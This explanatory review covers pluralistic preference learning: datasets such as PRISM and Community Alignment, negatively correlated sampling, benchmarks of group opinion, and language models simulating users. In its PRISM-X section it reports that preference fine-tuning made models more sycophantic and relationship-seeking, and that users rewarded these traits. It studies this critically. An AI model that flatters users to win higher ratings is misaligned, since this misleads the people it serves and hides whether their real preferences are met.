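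Raj then checked whether demographic information could replace the individual estimates. Of six attributes, including age, education and political orientation, only gender was significantly related to the lines after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8 per cent of the variation in offsets. Adjusting the scores therefore required identifiers. This finding concerns how people use a scale, and demographics might better predict which answers they like. The adjustment also left the accuracy of predicted choices unchanged at 68.3 per cent, because a line with a positive slope never changes the order of two answers. Much of the apparent disagreement in raw scores can therefore be irrelevant to which answer a person should receive.

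### Preferences that raters had no chance to express

The Community Alignment paper argues that PRISM and similar datasets have a deeper problem than the number of raters. According to the paper, people want different things from a model, but current models' default answers resemble one another, so raters who choose among those answers cannot express an uncommon preference. The training data then lack the information any method would need to learn that preference.

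To test the claim that people differ, the team surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing, and showed each participant 20 of them with four answers to each. The team hand-picked three of the answers, two representing opposite values and one a balance between them. The fourth was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta.

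The analysis focuses on two contrasts from the World Values Survey. One is between traditional, often religious values and "secular-rational" ones. The other is between "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, and "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy. The team scored each participant from 0 to 1 on both. Scores centred on the balanced position in every country, but a substantial share of people fell on each side of both contrasts.

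Some of that spread is chance. If the two contrasts had about 21 prompts each, a participant's score on either is based on about seven choices. Someone who picked at random among the three hand-written answers would have an expected score of 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.15, and could easily land in any quadrant. The main analysis also leaves out every choice of the default Llama answer, which a person satisfied with current models would choose. The survey is good evidence that people disagree, but weaker evidence of how many hold a particular combination of values.

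To test the claim that models are alike, the team gave the same prompts to 21 models. A GPT-4o judge compared each answer with the balanced one and classified its values. The judge had agreed with the labels on the hand-picked answers 80 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the language and contrast. In English, all 21 models gave mainly secular-rational and self-expression answers. Only 41 per cent of people's scores were at or above the models' lowest scores on both contrasts. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

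When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt, at least one was traditional only 15 per cent of the time on average, and at least one was a survival answer 30 per cent of the time. If the four answers are independent, the 15 per cent figure means that the model gives a traditional answer about 4 per cent of the time, since 1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15. A rater comparing two such answers would then see a traditional one beside a different one in only about 8 per cent of pairs. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of each word less predictable, had no consistent effect on the range of values.

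The team illustrate the consequence with the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model almost never writes the first kind, the dataset will contain hardly any comparisons between the two. Recruiting more religious raters wouldn't help, because they would still be choosing among secular answers.

### Negatively correlated sampling

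The team proposes negatively correlated sampling as a remedy, in which the presence of one kind of answer in a set makes another answer of that kind less likely. They ask a model once for four answers that represent diverse values, instead of asking the same question four times. The model generates each answer with the earlier ones in its context, so the next answer can differ from them. This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15 to 60 per cent and the share with a survival answer from 30 to 53 per cent, although the request did not mention either value.

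To test whether better coverage improves learning, the team paired PRISM's opening prompts with three sets of answers: independent answers from Llama-3.3-70B, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated answers from Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o then judged which answer in each comparison best matched a given set of values, such as traditional values.

The team used the labelled data to adapt two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in four ways: examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on the chosen answers, DPO, and a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO. They measured how often the judge preferred an adapted model's answers to the original model's. With independent answers, whether from one model or 21, the win rates of the fine-tuned models stayed close to 50 per cent. With negatively correlated answers, they rose to roughly 70 to 90 per cent. The improvement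 extended to secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models already favoured. When all the answers in a set lean the same way, people's choices between them give little information about even the common preference.

These results support the causal part of the argument well, because the answers changed while the prompts, the judge and the training methods stayed the same. But the claim that "no method can learn" uncommon preferences is too strong. A small share of the independent sets contained a relevant contrast, and a method might have learned from it with a larger dataset or by concentrating on those sets.

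The judge in this experiment is also a constructed user, which replaced PRISM's participants and applied one value consistently. It both labelled the data and scored the results. On 120 hand-labelled PRISM comparisons, it was right 86 per cent of the time for traditional against secular-rational values and 78 per cent for survival against self-expression. The experiment shows that the choice of answers to compare can prevent learning even when the rater is unusually consistent. It doesn't measure whether people with traditional values prefer the resulting models.

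Negatively correlated sampling also leaves gaps. Two in five sets still had no traditional answer. Asking for diverse values doesn't particularly encourage variation in length, difficulty or tone, so a minority that cares about those may be no better off. The answers can also only reflect how the model represents a minority's preferences, which may be a caricature. Asking members of the group to write or check some answers would help with this.

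Changing the answers people choose between also changes what an averaging method learns, as in Shirali and colleagues' electric-vehicle example. A deliberately varied set is better for finding out how people differ, but the resulting average describes choices among unusual sets of answers, so a developer shouldn't treat it as a neutral estimate of what most users want from ordinary sets.

### Community Alignment

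The team used this sampling to build Community Alignment. The February 2026 version has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the five surveyed countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In each comparison, the annotator chose one of four answers. For the opening turn, three answers came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was a default Llama answer.

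Annotators judged answers to opening prompts, some written by the team and some by the annotators themselves. On 2,582 of the team's prompts, at least ten people judged the same four answers, so an experimenter can see how opinions split and which annotators repeatedly choose against the majority. These prompts account for at least 25,820 comparisons, or 11 per cent of the dataset. For the prompts annotators wrote themselves, as for all prompts in PRISM, only one person's choice is available.

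About 35 per cent of random samples of ten people will include nobody from a group that makes up 10 per cent of the population, so an experimenter has to combine that group's choices over many prompts.

The median annotator in Community Alignment took part in 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, which makes it more practical to adapt a method to some of a person's conversations and test it on others. Community Alignment also has more evidence about each disagreement. However, its annotators come from only five countries, a narrower geographical range than PRISM's, and only a subset of 2,215 people is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

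### Choosing between two answers or among three

Even with good candidate answers, an experimenter may not be able to recover what kinds of users there are. As the 80–20 example showed, one anonymous choice per person between two answers isn't enough to determine whether users disagree with each other or each waver between the answers. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that data on many different pairs may not help either. Their example is a population in which half of the users have exactly the opposite tastes to the other half.

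Suppose half of users like long answers and half like short ones. The first half give long, medium and short answers rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the second half give them −2, 0 and 2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first half choose long over medium 88 per cent of the time and the second half do so 12 per cent of the time. The average is 50 per cent for this and every other pair, just as it would be if nobody cared about length.

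Now let each person choose a favourite from all three. Someone who likes long answers will pick the long one about 87 per cent of the time, medium 12 per cent and short 2 per cent. The other half show the reverse pattern. The two populations no longer look the same:

| Share of choices | Half like long answers, half like short | Nobody cares about length |
|---|---|---|
| Long, when the other answer is medium | 50% | 50% |
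| Long, when the other answer is short | 50% | 50% |
| Medium, when the other answer is short | 50% | 50% |
| Long, from all three | 44% | 33% |
| Medium, from all three | 12% | 33% |
| Short, from all three | 44% | 33% |

The difference shows in the results for the medium answer. It is competitive in every pair, but when people choose among all three answers, it is rarely anyone's favourite in the divided population.

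Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 theorem from econometrics to show that a researcher can recover the whole distribution of tastes if unlimited users each choose once from at least three answers. The theorem assumes that a user's reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, and that the answers vary enough in those features. It also assumes that people's tastes are independent of the prompts and answers they see. This is doubtful for PRISM, because participants wrote their own prompts, and Kirk and colleagues found some relationships between participants' backgrounds and the topics they raised.

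Stable identifiers can also solve this problem by linking each person's choices. In the example, suppose each person compares a long answer with a medium one on two different prompts. In the divided population, a person makes the same choice both times 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if nobody cares about length. Two linked choices per person are therefore enough to tell these populations apart. But Chidambaram and colleagues show that recovering one person's full set of weights requires at least as many sufficiently different comparisons from that person as there are weights, which is impractical for a complex reward model.

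They also tested the idea with constructed users who chose between phrases about personality. Two types of user, each making up 30 per cent of the total, had exactly opposite tastes, and a third type made up the other 40 per cent. Each user made only one choice, so the data had no repeated choices from the same user to link. Their method, EM-DPO, estimates the probability that each user belongs to each type and trains a separate policy for each type.

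| Training | Type 1 | Type 2 (opposite of type 1) | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate DPO with the true types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Using choices among three answers instead of two raised accuracy for the two opposed types, by 7 and 3 points, and slightly lowered it for the third. The results were still far below what the policies achieved when the researchers supplied the true types. Part of the gain may simply come from the extra information in a choice among three answers. The theorem shows that the types can in principle be recovered from unlimited data, but this experiment suggests that it is difficult with realistic amounts.

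PRISM and Community Alignment both contain judgements on up to four answers at once, linked to the person who made them. Many training methods expect pairs, but an experimenter who splits the judgements into pairs and drops the participant identifiers loses the information that distinguishes a divided population from an indifferent one.

### Benchmarks of group opinion

OpinionQA contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, with the answers of 60 American demographic groups. Santurkar and colleagues put each question to a model, read off the probability it assigned to each option, and compared the result with each group's answers. Total variation distance would treat every wrong option as equally wrong, so they used the Wasserstein distance, which counts how many steps along the scale each bit of probability would have to move. The score for a question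 with N options is

1 − Wasserstein distance / (N − 1)

If everyone in a group answers "A great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always answers "A fair amount" scores 0.67, and one that always answers "Not at all" scores 0. The benchmark averages the scores over all questions.

The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all long since superseded. Here are the scores of three OpenAI models for five political groups. OpenAI had tuned only the last model on human feedback.

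| Group | ada | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The tuned model matched every group less well than davinci did, with a drop of 11 points for very conservative people and 5 points for liberals. It often put nearly all its probability on one answer, such as over 99 per cent on approval of Joe Biden. All nine models represented some groups poorly, including people over 65, widowed people and Mormons. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually improved the match a little, but did not remove these gaps.

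Ada was a small model, yet it had the highest score of all nine for each political group. This may reflect the measure more than the model, because a model can score well without having a definite answer to any question. Suppose half of a group answers "A great deal" and half "Not at all". A model that spreads its probability evenly over the four options scores 0.83, while one that always answers "A great deal", as half of the group does, scores 0.5.

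CommunityBench has a similar weakness. Lin and Wei built it from 12,149 Reddit posts in 6,919 communities, each with about four comments as candidate answers. Models receive a profile of the community and must pick its favourite comment, predict how support divides among the comments, write a suitable answer, or identify which community a pattern of votes came from. DeepSeek-V3 was the best of 17 models at picking the favourite, choosing correctly 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing.

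DeepSeek-R1's predictions of how support would divide among the comments were the closest to the communities' real distributions by the benchmark's distance measure. But the comment it ranked first was the community's favourite only 10 per cent of the time, and its ranking was almost unrelated to the real one. It probably predicted nearly equal support for every comment, which is rarely far from the truth when opinion is fairly evenly divided. A low distance therefore does not guarantee that a model has any information about the community.

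Lin and Wei also found that accuracy was lower in communities with fewer subscribers, which is relevant to numerical minorities. They attribute this to having less data about those communities. However, small communities also cast fewer votes, so their recorded favourites are less reliable, and even a perfect model would score lower on them. The vote counts are estimates, because Reddit publishes only the difference between votes for and against.

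GlobalOpinionQA gives the distribution of each country's answers to questions about politics, religion, economics and other subjects. Chidambaram and colleagues used it to test EM-DPO on four countries of unequal size. They calculated their figures as if each country received whichever trained policy suited it best on the test data, so the figures are somewhat optimistic for EM-DPO.

| Country | Share of users | Ordinary DPO | EM-DPO |
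|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 15% | 68.1% | 71.0% |
| Indonesia | 20% | 73.2% | 71.5% |
| Mexico | 30% | 75.4% | 74.7% |
| Pakistan | 35% | 75.4% | 76.7% |

The smallest group gained the most accuracy, but the next smallest lost the most.

### Matching a group and serving one of its members

The users in that experiment were simulated from group data, which doesn't record how one person's answers relate to each other. To create a Mexican user, Chidambaram and colleagues drew an answer to each question from Mexico's national distribution. In that distribution, 84 per cent supported using the army to fight drug traffickers, 13 per cent opposed it and 3 per cent gave no opinion. Every simulated Mexican therefore has the same 84 per cent chance of supporting the policy, and once a user's nationality is known, their answer to one question doesn't help predict their answer to another. A real opponent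 of the policy holds that view consistently and probably has related views on policing and government.

A method can thus learn Mexico's distribution perfectly without learning anything about the Mexicans who disagree with most of their compatriots. If it reproduces the national frequencies, an opponent gets an answer that matches their view only 13 per cent of the time. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) treats OpinionQA's demographic groups as users to study whether competing models can together serve everybody. It finds some groups harder to serve than others, but this result is also about each group's combined answers, so it doesn't represent members who dissent from them.

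People's opinions on a subject differ from their preferences about answers. Someone who opposes a policy may still want a model to explain both sides, check a fact or help write a speech in favour. Participants in PRISM's survey rated how important it was that a model reflect their values. The average was 54 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 26, while the averages for factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were between 86 and 89. So people disagree about whether a model should share their opinions, but an opinion benchmark gives the highest score to a model that does.

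Even people's stated preferences about models predicted their ratings poorly. Kirk and colleagues asked participants before the conversations which qualities mattered to them, and afterwards how well their favourite answer had done on those qualities and why they had chosen it. The later ratings correlated only weakly with the earlier ones, which the researchers suggest may be due to the particular conversation, the models or the design of the task. An experimenter who wants to know whether a method serves someone therefore needs that person's judgement of actual answers.

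Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA a probe and warn developers against indiscriminately optimising for it, partly because matching a group's views more closely isn't always desirable. It can show whose opinions a model rarely produces. This is useful to know before collecting preference data, because those opinions are the most likely to be missing from the answers raters see.

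## Language models playing the part of users

A preference dataset covers only the answers that people saw. A newly trained policy produces new answers, and bringing the same people back to judge them is slow and expensive. Many researchers therefore describe a person to a language model and ask it to judge the answers as that person would.

A persona-prompted user differs from a constructed user because its choices can be wrong. If an experimenter tells GPT-4 to prefer concise answers, that instruction fully defines the user's preference. If the experimenter instead describes a retired nurse in Chile who values honesty, the model has to predict what she would think of a particular answer, and a real woman of that description might disagree. With persona prompting, the experimenter does not have to decide in advance what a minority wants, but loses the known correct answer that makes constructed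 users convenient.

### PERSONA

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2025) built *PERSONA*, a large test bed of this kind, because they think current preference optimisation reinforces majority views. They used US census data to generate 1,586 profiles that mix demographic and more idiosyncratic attributes. Language models playing these people supplied 317,200 feedback pairs on 3,868 prompts. This gives 200 pairs per profile and about 82 per prompt, both far more than in PRISM.

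Human judges checked how well the models played their roles, and the resulting benchmark, PERSONA Bench, scores alignment methods against the simulated people's preferences. But the people in the profiles don't exist, so the judges couldn't ask them what they wanted. A judge can only say whether a choice is plausible for, say, a rural Baptist teacher, and the most plausible choice may be the one that fits the stereotype. This kind of check would misjudge people whose preferences differ from what others expect of their group.

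Even when people approve of a model's portrayal of them, that is weak evidence that it will answer as they would. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), 12 people helped design agents to represent them on household energy. GPT-5 wrote a description of each participant from a survey, and the participant corrected and tested it in an interview. Most came to feel that their agent represented them well, but on five further scenarios the agents' answers matched their owners' only some of the time and were much more alike than the people's. The sample is tiny, but the study shows why a simulator needs testing against choices that the real person makes independently.

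### PRISM-X with real users

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) carried out that test on a large scale in *PRISM-X*. They invited PRISM's participants back almost two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Ninety-two per cent of them agreed that their 2023 description of ideal AI behaviour still held, which matters because the researchers had trained their models on the old data.

Each participant compared four models:

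- The original model was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.
- The pooled model was the same model after ordinary DPO on all participants' PRISM choices.
- The personalised model learned from the same choices together with the identity of the person who made them. For each user it learned ten vectors that go in front of the prompt, built as a weighted mixture of vectors that all users share. Its training loss had the same two parts as that of the shared personalised model in Dong and colleagues' study.
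- The prompted model had no extra training but received a description of the user in its instructions. Depending on the participant, this contained demographic details alone or also a summary that GPT-4o had written from their PRISM data, and the model had 8 or 70 billion parameters.

Each participant wrote an opening prompt and chose the best of four unlabelled answers, shown in random positions. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked and rated them, and said how much they would pay for each. Everyone did this four times, once for each of PRISM's three kinds of conversation and once on a new subject, their emotional wellbeing.

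| | Personalised | Pooled | Original | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of opening choices | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Odds of ranking first after the conversation, relative to the original | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Rating out of 100, relative to the original | +5.8 | +4.3 | 0 | −3.6 |
| Weekly price, relative to the original | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | 0 | −$0.22 |

Both fine-tuned models clearly beat the original, but the personalised model was only slightly better than the pooled one. The gap between them was statistically significant in ratings, at about 1.5 points, but not in final rankings. In opening choices, the gap of 3.3 points narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on the choices of a varied group of people, and only a little from using information about who was asking.

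Kirk and colleagues point out that a pooled model can adapt to people indirectly, because people with different preferences often ask about different things. If mostly religious users ask about prayer, the model can learn to answer those questions the way they like without knowing who is asking. This would help some minorities, but not users who ask the same questions as everybody else and want different answers.

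The averages give little information about minority users in particular. The observed difference in ratings could come from personalisation raising every participant's ratings by 1.5 points, or from it raising the ratings of one participant in ten by about 15 points and leaving the rest unchanged.

The prompted model did poorly partly because its answers were short. Its first answers averaged 262 characters, against 306 for the original model and about 355 for the fine-tuned ones, and each extra 100 characters multiplied a first answer's odds of being chosen by 1.57. After adjustment for length, the prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant, and the pooled model's advantage was much smaller. The personalised model kept a significant advantage in opening choices, rankings and ratings, which is the study's best sign that this model had learned something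 about individuals beyond a general preference for long answers.

### The traits that fine-tuning amplified

The researchers had GPT-5.4 score the models' side of the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the other models on sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (behaving like a friend) and 0.46 higher on specificity. They were slightly less opinionated, by 0.11 points.

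Participants tended to give higher ratings for the traits that had increased. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, each point of sycophancy with 2.3, and each point of relationship-seeking with 1.1. Multiplying each trait's increase by its figure gives a total of about 4 points, most of the fine-tuned models' advantage over the original. These are correlations, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

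Kirk and colleagues worry about the long-term effects of flattery and emotional attachment. The result also makes it harder to test whether a method serves users with minority preferences. A method can raise such a user's ratings by giving more detail and praise, which most people like in the short term, without learning the preference that sets that user apart.

### PRISM-X with simulated users

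The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. Its instructions contained the participant's demographic details and their own descriptions of their values and how an AI should behave. In one condition, GPT-4o read the real participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it received only the topic, held its own conversations with the four models and then ranked them.

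Four models make six pairs. The researchers measured agreement between a simulated and a real ranking with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed ones give −1, and random ones average 0. The results cover 1,855 matched trials from 497 people.

| | Same favourite | Average τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
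| Random ranking | 25% | 0 | 50% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 | 56% |
| GPT-4o reading the person's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 | 61% |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 | about 79% |

The last row compares each participant's ranking with the ratings the same person gave in the same trial. This standard is demanding because people would probably agree with themselves less if they repeated the trial a month later. Even so, GPT-4o identified the right favourite from its own conversations only 7 percentage points more often than chance.

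The simulations matched human judgements much better on each model's overall popularity. The researchers estimated popularity from the rankings, and the simulated and real estimates correlated at 0.99 when GPT-4o read the human conversations and 0.98 when it held its own. However, each correlation compares only four numbers, one per model, and the simulation that reached 0.99 wrongly put the pooled model above the personalised one. The simulation with its own conversations got the order right. A third version, in which GPT-4o started from the participant's real opening prompt, swapped the original and prompted models. All three versions found that fine-tuning helped, but their results differed on whether personalisation added anything. This isn't surprising, because the human difference was also small, but it is the comparison that matters to a researcher testing a personalised method.

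GPT-4o can rank models well overall but poorly for individual users because it shares many of people's preferences. Length, specificity and sycophancy increased a model's chance of ranking first about as much with simulated users as with real ones. Since the fine-tuned models had more of all three, a simulator could rank them first without any information about the individual user.

Some errors also cancel out in the average. Participants ranked the first model displayed as best 24 per cent of the time and the last 29 per cent. When GPT-4o held the conversations itself, it ranked the first model best 45 per cent of the time and the last 7 per cent. Because the order was random, this bias did not favour any one model overall, but it made individual rankings much less accurate.

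The simulated conversations differed from the real ones too. On the same 1-to-10 scales, simulated users averaged 3.4 for sycophancy and 2.3 for naturalness, while real users averaged 1.2 and 7.3. Simulated users also repeated details from their profiles much more. The models responded by becoming more specific and opinionated, so the simulated users were judging different behaviour from what the real person would have seen. Flattery from a real user tended to make the model's next turn more flattering, while flattery from a simulated user tended to make it less so.

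### The argument from simulation

A researcher who tests a method on simulated minority users and claims that it will help real ones needs an argument along these lines:

1. The profile carries the information that determines which answers a user prefers.
2. The language model uses that information when it judges answers.
3. Its errors are no larger for users with minority preferences than for anyone else.
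4. Therefore, a gain for simulated minority users predicts a gain for real ones.

### What a profile leaves out

A short profile fits many different people. For this reason, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that a model can produce people with different tastes in two runs from the same profile without making an error.

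A study of professional philosophers illustrates the problem. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) tested whether language models could reproduce the positions of 277 philosophers from their profiles on the website PhilPeople, which included demographic details and areas of specialisation. Two philosophers of the same age who both specialise in free will may disagree about whether it exists, and these details would not reveal which of them believes in it.

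PRISM-X supports the same conclusion, although less directly. The personalised model learned only from people's choices, and Kirk and colleagues suggest that it picked up preferences that do not follow demographic categories and are hard to put into words. If so, even a long written profile would omit them. The prompted model's failure is weak evidence for this, because its short answers explain much of the failure and the researchers used small models and simple prompts.

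More detailed information about a person can make a simulation much more accurate. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers interviewed people for two hours and built simulated respondents from the transcripts. The simulations reproduced participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85 per cent as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later. Such interviews are too expensive for most large datasets, and opinions given in a survey are different from preferences between a model's answers. For a user with minority preferences, the profile must also cover the subject on which she differs from most people. If it omits that she is a vegetarian, the simulator will probably give her ordinary tastes in recipes.

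### Whether the model uses the profile

Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, compared simulated and real choices in 29 tests of visual designs, such as app screens and notifications, with 2,073 participants. The tests contained 78 tasks, each a choice between designs. In the main simulation, GPT-4.1 received a description of the whole audience, including its mix of ages, education and personalities, and answered for 20 people at a time. The design it chose most often was also the participants' favourite in 53 per cent of tasks, and the distribution of its choices differed significantly from theirs in 44 per cent.

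When the researchers replaced the detailed description with a generic one, the second figure rose to only 46 per cent and the other measures hardly changed. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) found a similar result for simulated first clicks on a page, where detailed personas were no more accurate than generic ones.

Either the model ignored the details, or age and personality have little to do with which screen people like, so using them would have changed nothing. An experimenter could find out which by checking whether the same details predict real participants' choices. The comparison also involves descriptions of an audience, while PERSONA and PRISM-X describe one person at a time.

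When Kuric and colleagues did prompt for one person at a time, the results got much worse. The choices differed significantly from people's in 91 per cent of tasks. On a scale where 0 means that everyone picks the same design and 1 means that all designs are equally popular, real participants averaged 0.86 and individually simulated ones 0.28. People with different profiles thus mostly received the same preference. (All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, a company whose platform runs tests with human participants, so replication by others would be valuable.)

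In other studies, profiles clearly affect the output. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a study of a European survey in which adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026), simulated professionals set priorities for reviewing clinical-trial candidates. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between profession and priority was 0.93 with persona descriptions and 0.06 without them.

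An association of 0.93 means that a person's profession almost determines their answer. Real people in the same profession usually disagree more than that, so a model that responds this strongly to a profile may be using it too rigidly and can still be wrong about the person.

How closely a model follows its profile also depends on the task. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) checked how often models kept to the traits in a profile when answering a survey and when chatting. For food preferences, the median model passed 81 per cent of checks in surveys but 49 per cent in chat, and for sports the figures were 67 and 34 per cent. In chat, models often fell back on a default choice or accepted a persuasive suggestion. They kept to health habits, values and attitudes to risk much better. A survey-style check of a simulator could therefore overstate how well it will keep an everyday preference through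 a conversation.

The wording of a persona can decide the result of an experiment. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) tried to reproduce a known effect, in which linking to a privacy policy changes how often people give false personal information. With personas written around security and privacy in general, at least 99 of 100 simulated users gave false information with or without a link. With personas written around the scenario, all 100 gave false information without a link and 21 with one, close to the published human result. But the scenario-based personas were the worst of four kinds at reproducing attitudes. An experimenter could not have known which personas to trust without the human result.

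### Larger errors for unusual people

Simulated populations vary less than real ones, and this alone tends to make errors larger for people far from the average. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* measures consensus collapse in models that simulate survey respondents and finds that the best fine-tuned model keeps only half of the spread in human answers. If the model shrinks everyone's position halfway towards the average, it is wrong by half a point about someone one point from the average, and by one and a half points about someone three points away.

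The shrinkage can be less even than this. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) found that on personality questionnaires, most models' simulated people fell into a few clusters near the centre of the human distribution, with almost nobody at the extremes. Adding more personas did not fill the gaps. Combining several models may not help much either. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) compared models' answers to 1,310 questionnaire items and found that the typical variance between models was 61 per cent lower when the prompt told them to answer as humans than when the prompt was neutral.

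Shi and Haupt found that all seven models they tested overstated how closely philosophers' views on different questions go together, an error that a comparison of averages would miss. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, found the same pattern when they compared 28 models with the General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions.

Suppose people split evenly on two yes-or-no questions, with 30 per cent saying yes to both, 30 per cent saying no to both, and 40 per cent giving mixed answers. A simulator that links the answers too strongly might produce 45, 45 and 10 per cent. It still matches the even split on each question, but it leaves out three quarters of the people with mixed views. Users whose views are each common but rarely held together can be a small minority, and they are the first users such a simulator underrepresents.

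In PRISM-X, simulated users' messages were also far more alike than real users', especially about emotional wellbeing. Groups of conversations that came mainly from simulated users were about general policy topics such as remote work and universal basic income. Only real users raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, or British immigration. Kirk and colleagues attribute this partly to GPT-4o's safety training. A method might therefore serve people badly on those subjects without the simulation revealing it.

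None of these studies measures how a simulator's accuracy in judging answers changes with a user's majority-vote accuracy. PRISM-X doesn't allow that comparison either, because it has one rater per opening prompt, as PRISM does. The evidence on whether simulators' errors are larger for minorities is therefore indirect, but most of it suggests that they are.

Such errors can mislead in two ways. If the simulator falls back on common tastes, its "minority" users will have the same preferences as the majority, and a method that neglects real minorities will appear to work. If it exaggerates the profile, a method that stereotypes people will score well.

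### Newer models as simulators

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Kirk and colleagues say that they tested a common but simple way of simulating users and that better methods already exist. Kuric and colleagues repeated their simulation with GPT-5.2, a reasoning model from late 2025. It picked the human favourite in 65 per cent of the 78 tasks, against 53 per cent for GPT-4.1. They found no significant improvement on any measure, but there were too few tasks to rule out a modest one.

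Training a model to be a better assistant may not make it better at simulating users. Kang and colleagues had seven open models continue real conversations as the human user, both before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Before that training, real people's messages were about as predictable to the models as their own output. Afterwards, their own output was very predictable and the human messages were much less so. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* likewise reports that general post-training had already flattened differences between cultures, that fine-tuning on survey data flattened them further, and that more random sampling didn't restore them. Preference optimisation is part of the usual post-training, so the simulators researchers use to test for consensus collapse may have the same problem.

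Kang and colleagues propose a "tandem" arrangement in which a model without assistant training writes several possible messages and an assistant model selects one. This gave the best overall accuracy and diversity in their experiments, but they tested predictions of what users would write. A simulator for preference experiments also has to predict which answer users would like. Training directly on human positions has had limited success so far. Shi and Haupt fine-tuned models with DPO on philosophers' answers, and *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes the improvement as only partial.

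### Ranking methods with an imperfect simulator

Researchers who use simulated users can reply that they only want to know which of two methods is better, and that a simulator that makes many mistakes about individual users may still rank the methods correctly.

A simple model shows when this works. Suppose the majority and minority want opposite answers, and a simulated minority user mistakenly picks the majority's answer in a share e of judgements. If a method gives minority users their preferred answer with probability m, its simulated score is

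m × (1 − e) + (1 − m) × e = e + (1 − 2e) × m

The simulated gain is therefore the real gain multiplied by 1 − 2e. With e = 0.3, a real gain of 20 points appears as 8. The better method still comes out ahead if e is below 0.5, mistakes are equally common for both methods, and there are enough test cases. At e = 0.5 the simulation gives no information about the group, and above 0.5 it ranks the methods backwards. So the defence is sound for comparisons within one group, even if the simulator is less accurate for minorities.

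It can fail when a method helps one group and harms another. Suppose the minority gains 20 points from a method and the majority loses 10, and e is 0.3 for the minority but 0.05 for the majority. The simulated gain is 8 points and the simulated loss is 9. With equal weight on the two groups, the method raises the average by 5 points but appears in simulation to lower it by half a point.

Kendall's τ has the form 1 − 2e, where e is the share of pairs in the wrong order. GPT-4o's averages in PRISM-X were 0.22 and 0.11, and part of the shortfall from 1 reflects people's own inconsistency. With an average as low as 0.11, the simulator could be putting most pairs of models in the wrong order for some users. For example, the average would be 0.11 if τ were 0.15 for 80 per cent of people and −0.05 for the rest.

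The existing evidence for the defence concerns whole populations. It includes the model rankings in PRISM-X and a study of 57 surveys about personal-care products, described in *Answering the persona, not the person*. In that study, simulated consumers reproduced people's ranking of the products by intention to buy, with about 90 per cent of the agreement expected if people repeated the same survey. As evidence against the defence, *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* found that a simulated ranking of two revisions to a legal letter reversed when the personas were removed, from a 17-point lead for one to a 16-point lead for the other. Other parts of the prompt also changed, so the personas may not be the whole cause, but the reversal shows that a simulated ranking can depend on details of the setup.

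An experiment would provide better evidence if it identified minority users by their own past choices, used simulated versions of them to predict how they would rank several methods, and then had the real users judge the same methods. Some of the methods should help the majority at the minority's expense. The experiment should also run the simulator with no profile and with another user's profile. If those versions predict the minority's ranking equally well, the simulation's success comes from tastes that everyone shares.

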